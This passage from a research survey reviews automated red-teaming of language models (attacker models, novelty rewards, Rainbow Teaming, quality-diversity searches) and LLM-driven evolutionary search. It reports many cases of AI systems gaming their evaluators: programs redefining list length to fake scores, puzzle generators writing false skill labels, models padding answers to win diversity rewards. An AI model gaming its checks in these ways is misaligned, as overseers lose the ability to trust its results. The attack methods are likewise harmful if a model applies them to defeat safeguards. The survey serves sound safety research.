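Some attackers also found ways to score without shooting. The original program recorded a strategy only when the attacker took a shot, so it missed these goals. The team then began to record the puck's last position before such a goal. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to define an exploit before seeing it.

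A fixed distance can also split one exploit into several. A backhand taken 2.1 metres further along counts as a new strategy, even if it beats the goalkeeper for the same reason. The rule can also separate strategies that do differ. Two attackers in the long experiment shot from almost the same place, but they skated in from opposite sides, and one used a backhand while the other used a snapshot.

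### Which strategies are exploits, and are they gone?

RAID returns strategies that score often, some of which may be good hockey. Neither the reward nor the list identifies the ones the designers would object to, so someone has to watch each strategy and decide. Before the first run, testers can reduce this work by adding known strategies to the list, such as moves the designers want to keep or exploits the studio hasn't fixed yet.

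Checking a fix is harder, because a second RAID experiment can miss a trick that still works. The two experiments used the same game and mostly found similar strategies, though in a different order, but the eighth strategy of each did not appear in the other.

The developers also can't reliably test for the weakness by running the old attacker against the new goalkeeper. The attacker has learned the exact details of the old version, so a small change in the goalkeeper's movements can make it fail even if the weakness remains. For now, a tester has to try the trick by hand.

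## Diversity-driven red teaming of language models, 2022–2026

A red team probes a system for inputs that make it fail. For a language model, the inputs are prompts (the text a user sends), and the usual failure is a harmful reply from a model trained to refuse. Originally, people wrote these prompts by hand. Since 2022, researchers have also used one language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make another, the target, misbehave.

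The attacker is an optimizer, like the hockey players that RAID trained against a goalkeeper. Its reward function is a judge, a third model that scores how harmful the target's reply is. The target's developers used a separate training signal to discourage harmful replies, so each harmful reply is a fault that this signal failed to prevent. Like other single-objective searches, an attacker that only tries to raise its score tends to find one fault and repeat it.

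An attack may succeed because the reward function that trained the target scored replies like the one it elicits too highly, or because the training never included a prompt of that kind. Only the first is an exploit of that function. To tell them apart, the red team would have to score the reply with the original reward function. The attacker can also exploit its own reward function by finding prompts that elicit harmless replies which the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

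### Attackers that repeat themselves

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The attacker used the same underlying model, and the judge was a smaller model that estimated the probability that a reply was offensive. They tried four ways of producing questions for the chatbot:

- Zero-shot generation gives the attacker a one-line instruction and no training.
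- Few-shot generation adds five earlier questions to the instruction as examples, favouring those that drew offensive replies.
- Supervised learning trains the attacker on earlier questions that worked.
- Reinforcement learning trains the attacker to raise the judge's score.

The last method also penalized the attacker for moving away from its original word probabilities. This KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was meant to stop the attacker from producing only one question. With the weakest penalty, over 40 percent of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 percent of them contained the same word. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers. The human questions were more often offensive themselves (36 percent, compared with at most 19 percent for reinforcement learning),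 so people and programs probably found different failures.

Only 3.7 percent of the zero-shot attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but it generated half a million of them and so found 18,444 failures. When questions take little compute to generate, plain sampling can find many failures, and optimization matters more for targets that rarely fail.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes a more extreme collapse. Its attacker normally earned extra reward for varied prompts within each batch. Without that reward, it settled on a very narrow set of prompts, whether it was trained to elicit toxic replies or untrue ones. One of these prompts repeats the same two words over and over.

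Newer models and more careful training have not removed the problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, which learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To measure variety, Tava converted eight attacks aimed at the same harmful behaviour into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and averaged the distances between them.

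After 24 updates, this spread had fallen to between 61 and 63 percent of the untrained attacker's in all three runs, while success against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the spread first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling. Saving attacks from several stages of training would therefore probably give more variety than using only the final attacker.

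### Paying the attacker for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added novelty to the attacker's reward. For a prompt *x* that draws a reply *y*, the attacker tries to maximize the average of

*R*(*y*) − β*D* − λ₀ log π(*x*) + λ₁*B*₁(*x*) + λ₂*B*₂(*x*)

The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty, as before. The other three reward variety:

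- The entropy bonus, −λ₀ log π(*x*), is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. It keeps the attacker's choices random.
- *B*₁ falls as the prompt shares more words and phrases with earlier prompts.
- *B*₂ falls as the prompt's meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, gets closer to that of earlier prompts.

The weights β and λ set how much each term counts. *B*₁ and *B*₂ compare a prompt with everything the attacker has written during training, much as novelty search compares a candidate with its archive. The entropy bonus doesn't make this comparison, so an attacker could raise it by choosing at random among the same few prompts.

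Hong and colleagues used an attacker with only 137 million parameters. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, a version that rewarded varied replies instead of varied prompts, and zero-shot and few-shot generation. In a task where the attacker extended film reviews to make the target continue them with toxic text, the novelty rewards made the prompts more varied without reducing the number of toxic replies. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the rewards also increased the number of toxic replies.

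Simpler ways to get variety helped less. Making the attacker's word choices more random increased variety, but far less than the novelty rewards did. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but reduced success. The entropy bonus alone had only a slight effect. Hong and colleagues averaged each method's results over three seeds, so their results do not show how varied the prompts from three ordinary attackers would have been if combined.

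They then attacked Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies. It had produced none in an earlier test by Meta. The attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier counted as toxic. But the four replies shown in the body of the paper are polite, muddled refusals to answer ordinary questions, including one about playing college football. The classifier gave them a 51 to 94 percent probability of being toxic. These look like exploits of the classifier, and if many of the other prompts are similar, the count reflects the classifier's faults more than Llama 2's. Novelty rewards can't prevent this, because the attacker also earns them for finding new ways to fool the classifier.

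### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites to prompts. Their main grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, which makes 100 cells. The search works as follows:

1. Write prompts for the risk categories and rewrite them in the attack styles to start the archive.
2. Pick a stored prompt at random, then pick a different cell as its destination. The program favours cells whose current prompts do worst.
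3. Ask a language model, the mutator, to rewrite the prompt for the new risk category and then for the new attack style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to that of the original.
5. Send the new prompt to the target. Ask the judge whether the reply is more harmful than the reply to the prompt already in the destination cell. The judge compares the two several times, in both orders, and the majority decides.
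6. Store the winner and go back to step 2.

The judge compares replies instead of scoring them because once a prompt has the highest possible score, no later prompt can beat it. An optimizer can also more easily exploit a judge that scores one reply at a time.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell first and then has the mutator write a prompt to fit it. This lets the program concentrate on weak cells and avoids the errors a classifier would make in sorting the prompts. But a cell's label then describes the prompt the mutator was instructed to write, which may differ from the one it wrote.

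After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92 percent of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe replies from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The figure was 98 percent for two models with weaker safeguards. GPT-4 agreed with people 81 percent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (83 percent), so these rates are reasonably trustworthy. In a separate search for prompts that elicit help with cyberattacks, an automatic check counted every prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80 and 94 percent.

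Samvelyan and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the search, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both succeeded less often than the full method, so a prompt that works in one cell can be a useful starting point for another.

Rainbow Teaming also compares its method with PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to obtain one chosen harmful reply. Both methods used the same mutator and were tested on a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours. Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, counted 14 successes among PAIR's 2,000 prompts, covering 11 behaviours, and 66 among the 1,000 prompts in Rainbow Teaming's archive, covering 41. The benchmark's stricter classifier counted 1 success for PAIR and 8 for Rainbow Teaming. The two methods may not have used equal amounts of computation, because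 the 1,000 prompts exclude any that the search tried and replaced.

Removing the similarity check in step 4 raised the success rate from 92 to 99 percent but filled the archive with near-copies of a few effective prompts. A score for shared wording, from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and a standard compression program shrank the archive to about a sixth of its size instead of a third. All 100 cells still had different labels, so measuring coverage alone would have missed the loss of variety.

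### What retraining on the archive did

The team then used the attacks to make Llama 2 more resistant to them. They built 15 archives and split the 1,500 prompts into 1,200 for training and 300 for testing. A larger model wrote a safe refusal for each training prompt, and the small Llama 2 learned to imitate them. On the 300 test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. Scores on two tests of general ability, in mathematics and factual knowledge, changed by less than one percentage point.

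But the test prompts came from searches against the old model. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the prompts in its archive succeeded, down from 92 percent before the retraining. Testing with old attacks had made the repair look nearly complete. They expect further rounds of attacking and retraining to help.

Samvelyan writes in his thesis that Rainbow Teaming has helped to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models. The published search succeeded in 92 percent of cells against one of these models, but it is unclear whether Rainbow Teaming had already been used to improve that version.

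### Specialised attackers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, returned to training attackers by reinforcement learning, but gave each one a particular job. Their method, QDRT, divides eleven attack styles among four attackers. Combined with 14 risk categories, the styles make a grid of 154 cells. At each step, an attacker receives one of its cells as a goal, and its reward is

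reward = (probability of the right risk category) × (probability of the right style) × (harm score)

Judge models estimate how harmful an attack is and the probabilities that it matches the category and style set as the attacker's goal. The reward is the product of these three numbers. An attack with a harm score of 0.9, an 80 percent chance of belonging to the right category and a 50 percent chance of having the right style gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If its style were certain to be right, the reward would be 0.72. An attacker that always used the same style would therefore lose reward whenever its goal was a different one.

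Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most often. It also stores successful prompts by cell for the attackers to keep learning from, which prevents one kind of prompt from dominating the training data.

Wang and colleagues trained QDRT and two other reinforcement learning methods five times each, with the same number of evaluations and training steps. One of the other two, REINFORCE, rewards only harm. The second uses GFlowNets, which train an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, rather than concentrate on the best one. The table shows the share of the grid that each method filled for three targets.

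| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Imitating labelled examples | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

QDRT did best on all three. The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair than the others, since Rainbow Teaming started from a weaker set of prompts. The fourth row is an attacker trained only to write example prompts given their risk category and style, without reinforcement learning. It filled at least as much of the grid as GFlowNets did, although its attacks on Llama and Gemma had a lower total harm score. So giving the attacker a risk category and style accounts for much of the variety.

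QDRT's gain over GFlowNets came from filling more cells, and its individual attacks were not much more harmful. On Llama 3.1, the total harm score divided by the number of filled cells is about 0.7 for both methods.

In an experiment on three smaller targets, four attackers without assigned styles did better than a single attacker trained with GFlowNets. Storing the prompts by cell improved the results further, and giving the attackers goals improved them again. Part of QDRT's advantage therefore comes from running several attackers, which any team could do with an ordinary method.

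These results count the same labels that QDRT was rewarded for producing, so QDRT had an advantage over methods with other goals. Wang and colleagues checked whether its lead depended on one style judge by having a different model relabel every attack. QDRT's combined score for harm and coverage fell by between 2 and 10 percent, but QDRT remained ahead on all three targets. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but they can't show whether eleven styles of the same request expose eleven different weaknesses or the same one.

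### Many cells from one weakness

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses MAP-Elites to map where models fail. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirect it is and how much authority the writer claims. Dividing both scales into 25 steps gives a grid of 625 cells. Two judge models score the reply in ten categories of harm, and the search uses the highest category score. Each search starts with 100 prompts and runs for 15,000 iterations.

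The search filled 394 cells against Llama 3 8B, and 370 of them held a prompt whose reply scored above 0.5. Munshi and colleagues count these as 370 distinct niches of vulnerability, but also describe the whole map as a single large region of failure. The second description seems better, because neighbouring cells differ by only 0.04 on a scale that a language model applied, and Llama 3 failed almost regardless of how the prompt was worded. The map for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was patchier, with failures in 146 of the 227 filled cells. A patchy map is more useful to developers because it shows which kinds of wording make a difference.

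*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, June 2026) compared four generations of Google's Gemma models. A program built each attack from a harmful request in a public benchmark, one of six strategies and one of six ways of encoding the text. The strategy, the encoding and the category of harm determined the attack's cell. Because the program assembled the attacks from these parts, the differences in wording were real and their labels were correct.

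Even so, much of the variety may have been superficial. On Gemma 3, 83 percent of the archived attacks in the cybercrime category succeeded. With so many combinations of strategy and encoding working, the model probably has a general weakness in that category that the attacks exploit in different ways. On Gemma 4, only 2 percent of the cybercrime attacks succeeded, compared with 53 percent of the misinformation attacks.

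The results for a category could also depend heavily on the seed. Copyright attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 3 percent of the time in two runs and 69 percent in the third. A team that ran the search once could easily have missed this weakness or thought the high rate was typical.

Few of the attacks carried over between generations. When Mitra replayed each archive on the other three models, between 1.4 and 7.9 percent of the attacks drew a harmful reply. A new search against Gemma 3 had a success rate of 34 percent, although the model would have looked fairly safe if tested only with archives from the other generations.

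Munshi and colleagues also tested three defences that filter or rewrite prompts before they reach Llama 3. With these defences in place, new searches found failures in 77, 70 and 27 percent of the cells that had failed before. The 27 percent figure may exaggerate how well that defence worked, because cells that the new search did not fill were also counted as no longer failing.

They argue further that no defence of this kind can remove such regions without blocking or altering legitimate prompts, as long as it treats similar prompts similarly. Their formula for the lowest score that a prompt can have after passing through the defence is

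0.5 − *L* × *K* × *d*

where *d* is the prompt's distance from the nearest safe one, *L* is how fast the harm score can change with distance, and *K* is how far the defence can stretch distances. They estimate *L* at 6.75 and *K* at between 13 and 23. If *d* is a distance on the grid, the formula gives a negative number for any prompt more than about 0.006 from a safe one, which is a small fraction of a cell's width. Scores can't be negative anyway, so the formula rules out very little. The replayed searches are the better evidence that these three defences left many failures in place.

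### Scores that depend on the judge

On a third target, GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72 percent of the grid, but no reply scored above 0.50. Munshi and colleagues interpret this as a hard ceiling on the model's misbehaviour, but the ceiling may come from the scoring. Judging by their settings, half of each score came from the judges' votes on whether a reply was harmful and half from the probabilities the judges gave, so a reply that no judge voted harmful could score at most 0.50. All the other methods they tried on this model, including random sampling, also peaked at exactly 0.50.

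In that case, neither judge would have found a harmful reply, which is still a good result for the model. But the average score of 0.47 would not indicate moderately harmful replies, and readers could infer little from the differences between cells on this map.

Mitra had to correct a larger problem in the Gemma study. The first version counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was harmless. The November 2026 version counts a reply only if the judge also classifies it as harmful.

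| Model | Replies that were not refusals | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation on both measures, and its attack success rate was higher in each of its three runs than in any run of Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance, and Mitra does not claim it. The stricter measure is also uncertain, because a larger judge agreed with 34 of 46 "harmful" labels, and the two judges agreed only weakly about harm after correcting for chance.

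The search itself still gives partial credit for harmless replies. An attack scores 0 if the target refuses, 0.3 if the answer is relevant but harmless, and 1 if it is relevant and harmful. Partial credit lets the search build on the 0.3 attacks when the target refuses most prompts, but it also fills cells with attacks that do not work. Cell counts from such an archive are useful only after someone removes these attacks.

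### Simpler search on the same budget

Munshi and colleagues gave each rival method the same 15,000 queries and sorted its prompts into the same grid. These methods included PAIR and TAP, which explores several rewrites of a prompt at once and drops the poor ones.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: filled | Llama 3 8B: failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B: filled | GPT-OSS-20B: failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 5% | 30 | 1% | 3 |
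| TAP | 42% | 255 | 26% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61% | 291 | 63% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63% | 370 | 36% | 146 |

PAIR is the most interesting method to compare with MAP-Elites because it makes up to 20 attempts at improving one prompt before moving to another, which is close to restarting an ordinary search. PAIR filled nearly as much of the grid as MAP-Elites on Llama 3 and far more on GPT-OSS-20B. But MAP-Elites found more failing cells on both models, and twice as many on GPT-OSS-20B. If those cells represent different weaknesses, this is good evidence for diversity search at equal search effort.

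The size of the lead is uncertain because the comparison has no error ranges. In a smaller experiment on five other models, the number of failing cells varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 84 for one model whose average was 128. The published figures also contain at least one error. They list 173 failing cells on Llama 3 for a method called GCG, which filled only 45 cells, or 7.2 percent of the grid.

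The Gemma study has a weaker baseline. Mitra sent each model 400 unaltered benchmark requests, and 5 to 11 percent drew harmful replies. Evolution appears to add 8 to 22 percentage points, but each evolutionary run tried about 10,000 attacks and kept only the best in each cell. Trying 10,000 random combinations of strategies and encodings and keeping the best would also have raised the success rate. Mitra credits an earlier paper, Mitra (2026), *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, with showing that MAP-Elites finds more diverse weaknesses than ordinary evolutionary search. That paper reports that MAP-Elites filled 36 of 216 cells, but it includes no ordinary evolutionary search for comparison.

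*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, November 2026) compared diversity search with ordinary evolution more directly, and without a grid. The program sorted similar prompts into groups, called species, during the search. It usually chose parents from within a species, and it stopped using species that no longer improved. The researchers did not have to choose risk categories or attack styles in advance, but they still had to define similarity.

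The experiments used two definitions of similarity between prompts. The first compares their sentence embeddings, and the second uses a model to judge whether each prompt logically implies the other. The experiments also formed species in two ways, either by gathering prompts around the highest-scoring member or by linking each prompt to its close neighbours. With the linking method, a chain of small steps can put two very different prompts in the same species.

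All versions started from the same 50 prompts and evaluated 2,000, in ten runs each. An OpenAI moderation tool scored the replies from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average score of the best 50 prompts in the median run.

| Similarity | How species form | Species at the end | Score of best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Around the best member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains of neighbours | 55 | 0.80 |
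| Logical implication | Around the best member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Logical implication | Chains of neighbours | 2 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary evolution | No species | None | 0.60 |

Every version with species had a higher median than ordinary evolution. But the runs varied so much that the advantage of chains over groups around a leader could be due to chance under either definition of similarity, and the small lead of 0.63 over 0.60 probably means little. The best prompts became more alike in every version as the search continued, and having more species did not reliably prevent this.

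The two versions that reached 0.80 did so in different ways. The version using logical implication joined prompts about unrelated topics in chains, and nearly all its grouped prompts ended up in one species. Among its candidates scoring above 0.9, Shelar and Desell found 70 ungrouped prompts that traced back to only seven topics, and 34 came from the same starting prompt. The version using embeddings had 21 species in that range, covering 20 topics.

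## Evolution driven by language models, and searches that fooled their own judges, 2024–2026

The searches described so far look for many solutions to a problem that people have set. Open-ended searches also generate new problems and have no fixed end point. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces them to artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the unending novelty of biological evolution on a computer. Language models have made such searches far more productive because they can rewrite a program sensibly instead of changing it at random. These searches have produced new algorithms, but also many exploits of the measures that guide the search.

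### Evolving problems and solutions together

The best-known early system is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published in 2019. It keeps a population of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a simulated two-legged walker. It repeats three steps:

1. Train each walker on its own course for a while.
2. Copy some of the courses with small changes, such as a wider gap or rougher ground. Discard copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favour those that differ most from earlier courses.
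3. Try the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over the course.

The third step lets a skill learned on one course help on another. In one run, a walker crossed flat ground on one knee. Its descendant had to stand up to get over the stumps on a second course, and later replaced the kneeling walker on the flat course.

A search for exploits could vary the conditions in the same way. For example, the exploit that earns the cleaning robot 40 points is worth using only in a nearly spotless house. A search that changed the house along with the robot's program could find that exploit. The search would need a different filter from POET's, because an easy exploit raises the score at once and POET might discard that house as too easy.

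### Language models that rewrite programs

Most random changes to a program break it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes an early alternative called Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model trained on code makes the changes. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to whole collections of code, and it has improved matrix multiplication algorithms that had stood for more than 50 years. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve shares with its open-source imitation, OpenEvolve:

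1. Choose one or more parent programs from the archive, partly by their scores.
2. Put the parent's code, the problem and some instructions into a prompt.
3. Have a language model propose a change to the code.
4. Run the new program and score it automatically.
5. Store the program with its score and return to step 1.

The loop runs hundreds or thousands of times. These systems keep separate populations, called islands, to stop one early success from taking over. The islands occasionally exchange their best programs. AlphaEvolve combines the islands with MAP-Elites.

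Other systems apply the loop to the program that does the rewriting. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. The archive grows into a branching tree of different agents.

The scorer in step 4 is a reward function, so it can have loopholes. A diversity search also rewards candidates for being different, so the measure of difference can be exploited too.

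A deliberate search for exploits is meant to fool the reward function, but it depends on a judge to confirm each exploit and a descriptor to sort it, and both can be wrong. For example, if a camera judges whether the cleaning robot has left the floor dirty, a robot that cleaned the floor properly and then smeared dirt on the lens would wrongly count as a new exploit.

### Safe answers that counted as successes

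The first version of Rainbow Teaming scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to label safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not elicit unsafe replies.

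MAP-Elites preserves such errors. If the classifier scores a false success 0.99 and a real attack in the same cell 0.90, the false success holds it. The search also keeps copying and altering the false success, so its strange wording can spread to other cells.

The team then switched to the judge used in the published version, which compares two replies. Samvelyan says this judge was more resistant to the problem. But it only ranks the replies, so one wins even if both are harmless, and the team still needs a separate test of whether the winning prompt works.

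### Puzzles with false labels

The second measure failed in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles to test language models. In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (2023), Pourcel, Colas and colleagues wanted difficult puzzles that together required many different combinations of skills, such as recursion or geometry. Their list of 20 skills gave an archive of 21,700 possible cells.

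In each round, ACES picks a cell at random and takes example puzzles from the nearest filled cells. It then prompts one language model, the generator, to write new puzzles that need the target skills. A second model tries to solve each puzzle 50 times, and the score is

difficulty = 100 × (1 − share of attempts that succeed)

ACES discards any puzzle that the solver never solves, since it may be impossible. A third model, the labeller, labels each remaining puzzle with the skills it needs, and those skills determine its cell.

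In early experiments with ACES, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the target skills in their descriptions. The labeller assigned the puzzles those skills, so ACES stored easy puzzles in cells meant for rare combinations of skills. Those cells held few other puzzles, so ACES often used the easy ones as examples, and the generator imitated their misleading descriptions in new puzzles.

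Dharna and colleagues retell the case with some different details. In their account, the archive started with only three puzzles, and the generator put the false claims in a comment at the top of the code. Most of the cells filled up, so the system appeared to be producing a wide range of sophisticated puzzles. They describe the generator as lying to the labeller, but ACES only prompts the generator and never trains it, so the generator did not have to learn to deceive. An occasional false description was enough, because the archive kept reusing the result.

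Pourcel and colleagues changed ACES so that a model describes each finished puzzle without access to the skills the generator was targeting, and the labeller then works from that description. They write that this mitigates the problem, but warn that any label or score from a language model can be exploited in the same kind of way.

The difficulty score was harder to exploit because it depended on real attempts to solve the puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues thought of a way to do it, though they did not see it happen. A puzzle could ignore the solver's answer and accept it at random one time in 50. It would have about a 64 percent chance of being solved at least once in 50 attempts, and if it was solved, it would typically score 98 or close to it.

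### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

Training a model for variety can create similar exploits. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, wanted to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing a model's answers. Their method, DQO, has the model write several responses to each prompt, turns them into sentence embeddings and rewards the group for

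sum of the responses' rewards + α × log det(*L* + *I*)

*L* is a table of the similarities between every pair of responses, *I* is the identity matrix, which keeps the calculation stable, and α sets the weight given to diversity. The determinant, det, is larger when the embeddings point in many different directions. For two responses with similarity *s*, the diversity term is log(4 − *s*²), which is about 1.10 if the responses are identical and 1.39 if they are unrelated. DQO also includes a KL penalty.

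The choice of diversity measure changed which cities a model recommended when asked 100 times. After training on the reward alone, it recommended Tokyo 97 times. When training rewarded the average distance between responses, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, because two groups of answers that are far apart are enough to keep the average high. With the determinant, it named eleven cities, although three of them accounted for 86 recommendations.

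Chen and colleagues then trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a reward that checked only the final answer. Correct solutions to the same problem tend to be similar, so they earn little for diversity. The model learned to add irrelevant text after the correct answer, which made its responses less alike without changing the answer that was checked. In one example, it worked out that a girl had 110 coins and then went on to an unrelated question about powers of five.

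When the researchers multiplied the diversity reward by each response's similarity to the prompt, the model added text that was only superficially related to it. For example, after correctly calculating the length of a man's lunch breaks, the model made up a problem about walking his dog.

The padding did not appear with a reward model that scored the whole response. But reward models have loopholes too. Dharna and colleagues recount how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a language model using a reward model that favoured positive sentiment, and every story the team tried turned into one about a wedding party.

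A team that adds a diversity reward to an exploit search should expect something similar. Once the search has one working exploit, it may be easier to add different irrelevant material to that exploit than to find another. Measuring diversity only on the part of the output that earns the reward would help, if the team can isolate that part.

### What AlphaEvolve's users found

AlphaEvolve's users regularly encounter such exploits. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used the system for three months on their own research problems. The participants created more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on their findings.

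A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but the programs it writes control what they pass to that function. One participant found a program that had created a new type of list and redefined its "length", so an evaluation function that relied on the list's length could receive a false number.

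Bäuerle and colleagues gave the participants a critique agent, a language model that reads an experiment's set-up before the run and looks for known ways to exploit it. Its prompt contains patterns the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. The researchers judged it effective at catching common loopholes early, which saves money because a full run can take days. Exploits still often appeared during the runs. One participant recalled that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating", and another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

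The participants adapted by starting with short runs, looking at pictures of what the programs built, then restarting with a corrected evaluation function. Some added a second measure, such as the best score among programs that broke no rules. The study is based on interviews and logs and does not count the exploits, so it can't show what share of them the critique agent caught. An agent that works from a list of known patterns is also least likely to help with new kinds of exploits, which a diversity search is supposed to find.

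### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a system that checks programs during the search. After a program is scored, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper does not let programs flagged as exploits become parents.

Vesper was tested on a standard geometry problem, in which a program has to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs and the check was off, the highest recorded score was more than 10 billion. With the check on, the agent flagged about 8 percent of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs in one configuration and 17 percent in another, but none of those written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

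Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they tested only two models on one problem, with two runs per configuration. A case that Dharna and colleagues describe is consistent with this conclusion. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier agents, but it did so by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold. The mold makes the player hallucinate, so monsters keep changing their appearance. Eventually, a nearby monster looked like the Oracle and the reward function recorded a success. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this exploit. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively, helped by a reward derived from a language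 model.

The benefit of Vesper's check is less clear. Ishibashi and colleagues say that it improved the results with the stronger model, but the best score in their table is no higher with the check on. Without the check, the best legitimate program scored 2.63599, after they excluded every score above 3. With the check, the best scores in the two configurations were 2.63599 and 2.63110. The check also used part of the budget, so Vesper could try fewer programs. On this problem, the search evidently found good programs without the check, even though exploits were among the possible parents.

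A team looking for exploits would instead keep the flagged programs in a separate archive and use them as parents for new programs, since a crude exploit might lead to a better one. In one configuration, Vesper flagged an average of 92 programs per run. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many different loopholes these programs used.

### Comparing searches at equal token cost

Evolutionary search might be worth its complexity if it found things that repeated sampling missed. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that most comparisons have favoured evolution by giving both methods the same number of attempts. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and users usually pay by the token. The prompt for an evolutionary attempt has to include the parent program and part of the archive.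 In their data, an evolutionary attempt used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with between 4,100 and 6,000 for writing a program from the task description alone.

They analysed 600 runs of OpenEvolve and two other evolutionary methods, all using GPT-5 mini. Each method had 40 runs of 200 attempts on each of five tasks. For comparison, they sampled 8,000 independent programs per task. The table shows how much higher evolution's best score was than sampling's after they removed exploits. Each range covers the three methods.

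| Task | Equal attempts | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points so that no three form a small triangle) | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Cloudcast (sending data between computing centres cheaply) | 2–6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 0% | 0% |

With equal token budgets, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The three larger leads were all on the Heilbronn problem, where revising an existing program kept producing better results.

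Counting tokens reduced the average lead from 9 percent to 7, a smaller difference than the paper's title suggests. Removing exploits mattered more in the most extreme case, transaction scheduling, where one method had appeared to beat sampling fivefold. Its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and without such programs the lead was 2 percent.

Evolution's small leads may be larger with other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average lead on the three scheduling and data-transfer tasks was 30 percent at equal token cost, and on Cloudcast it was over 50 percent. The main comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, and by then sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still getting better.

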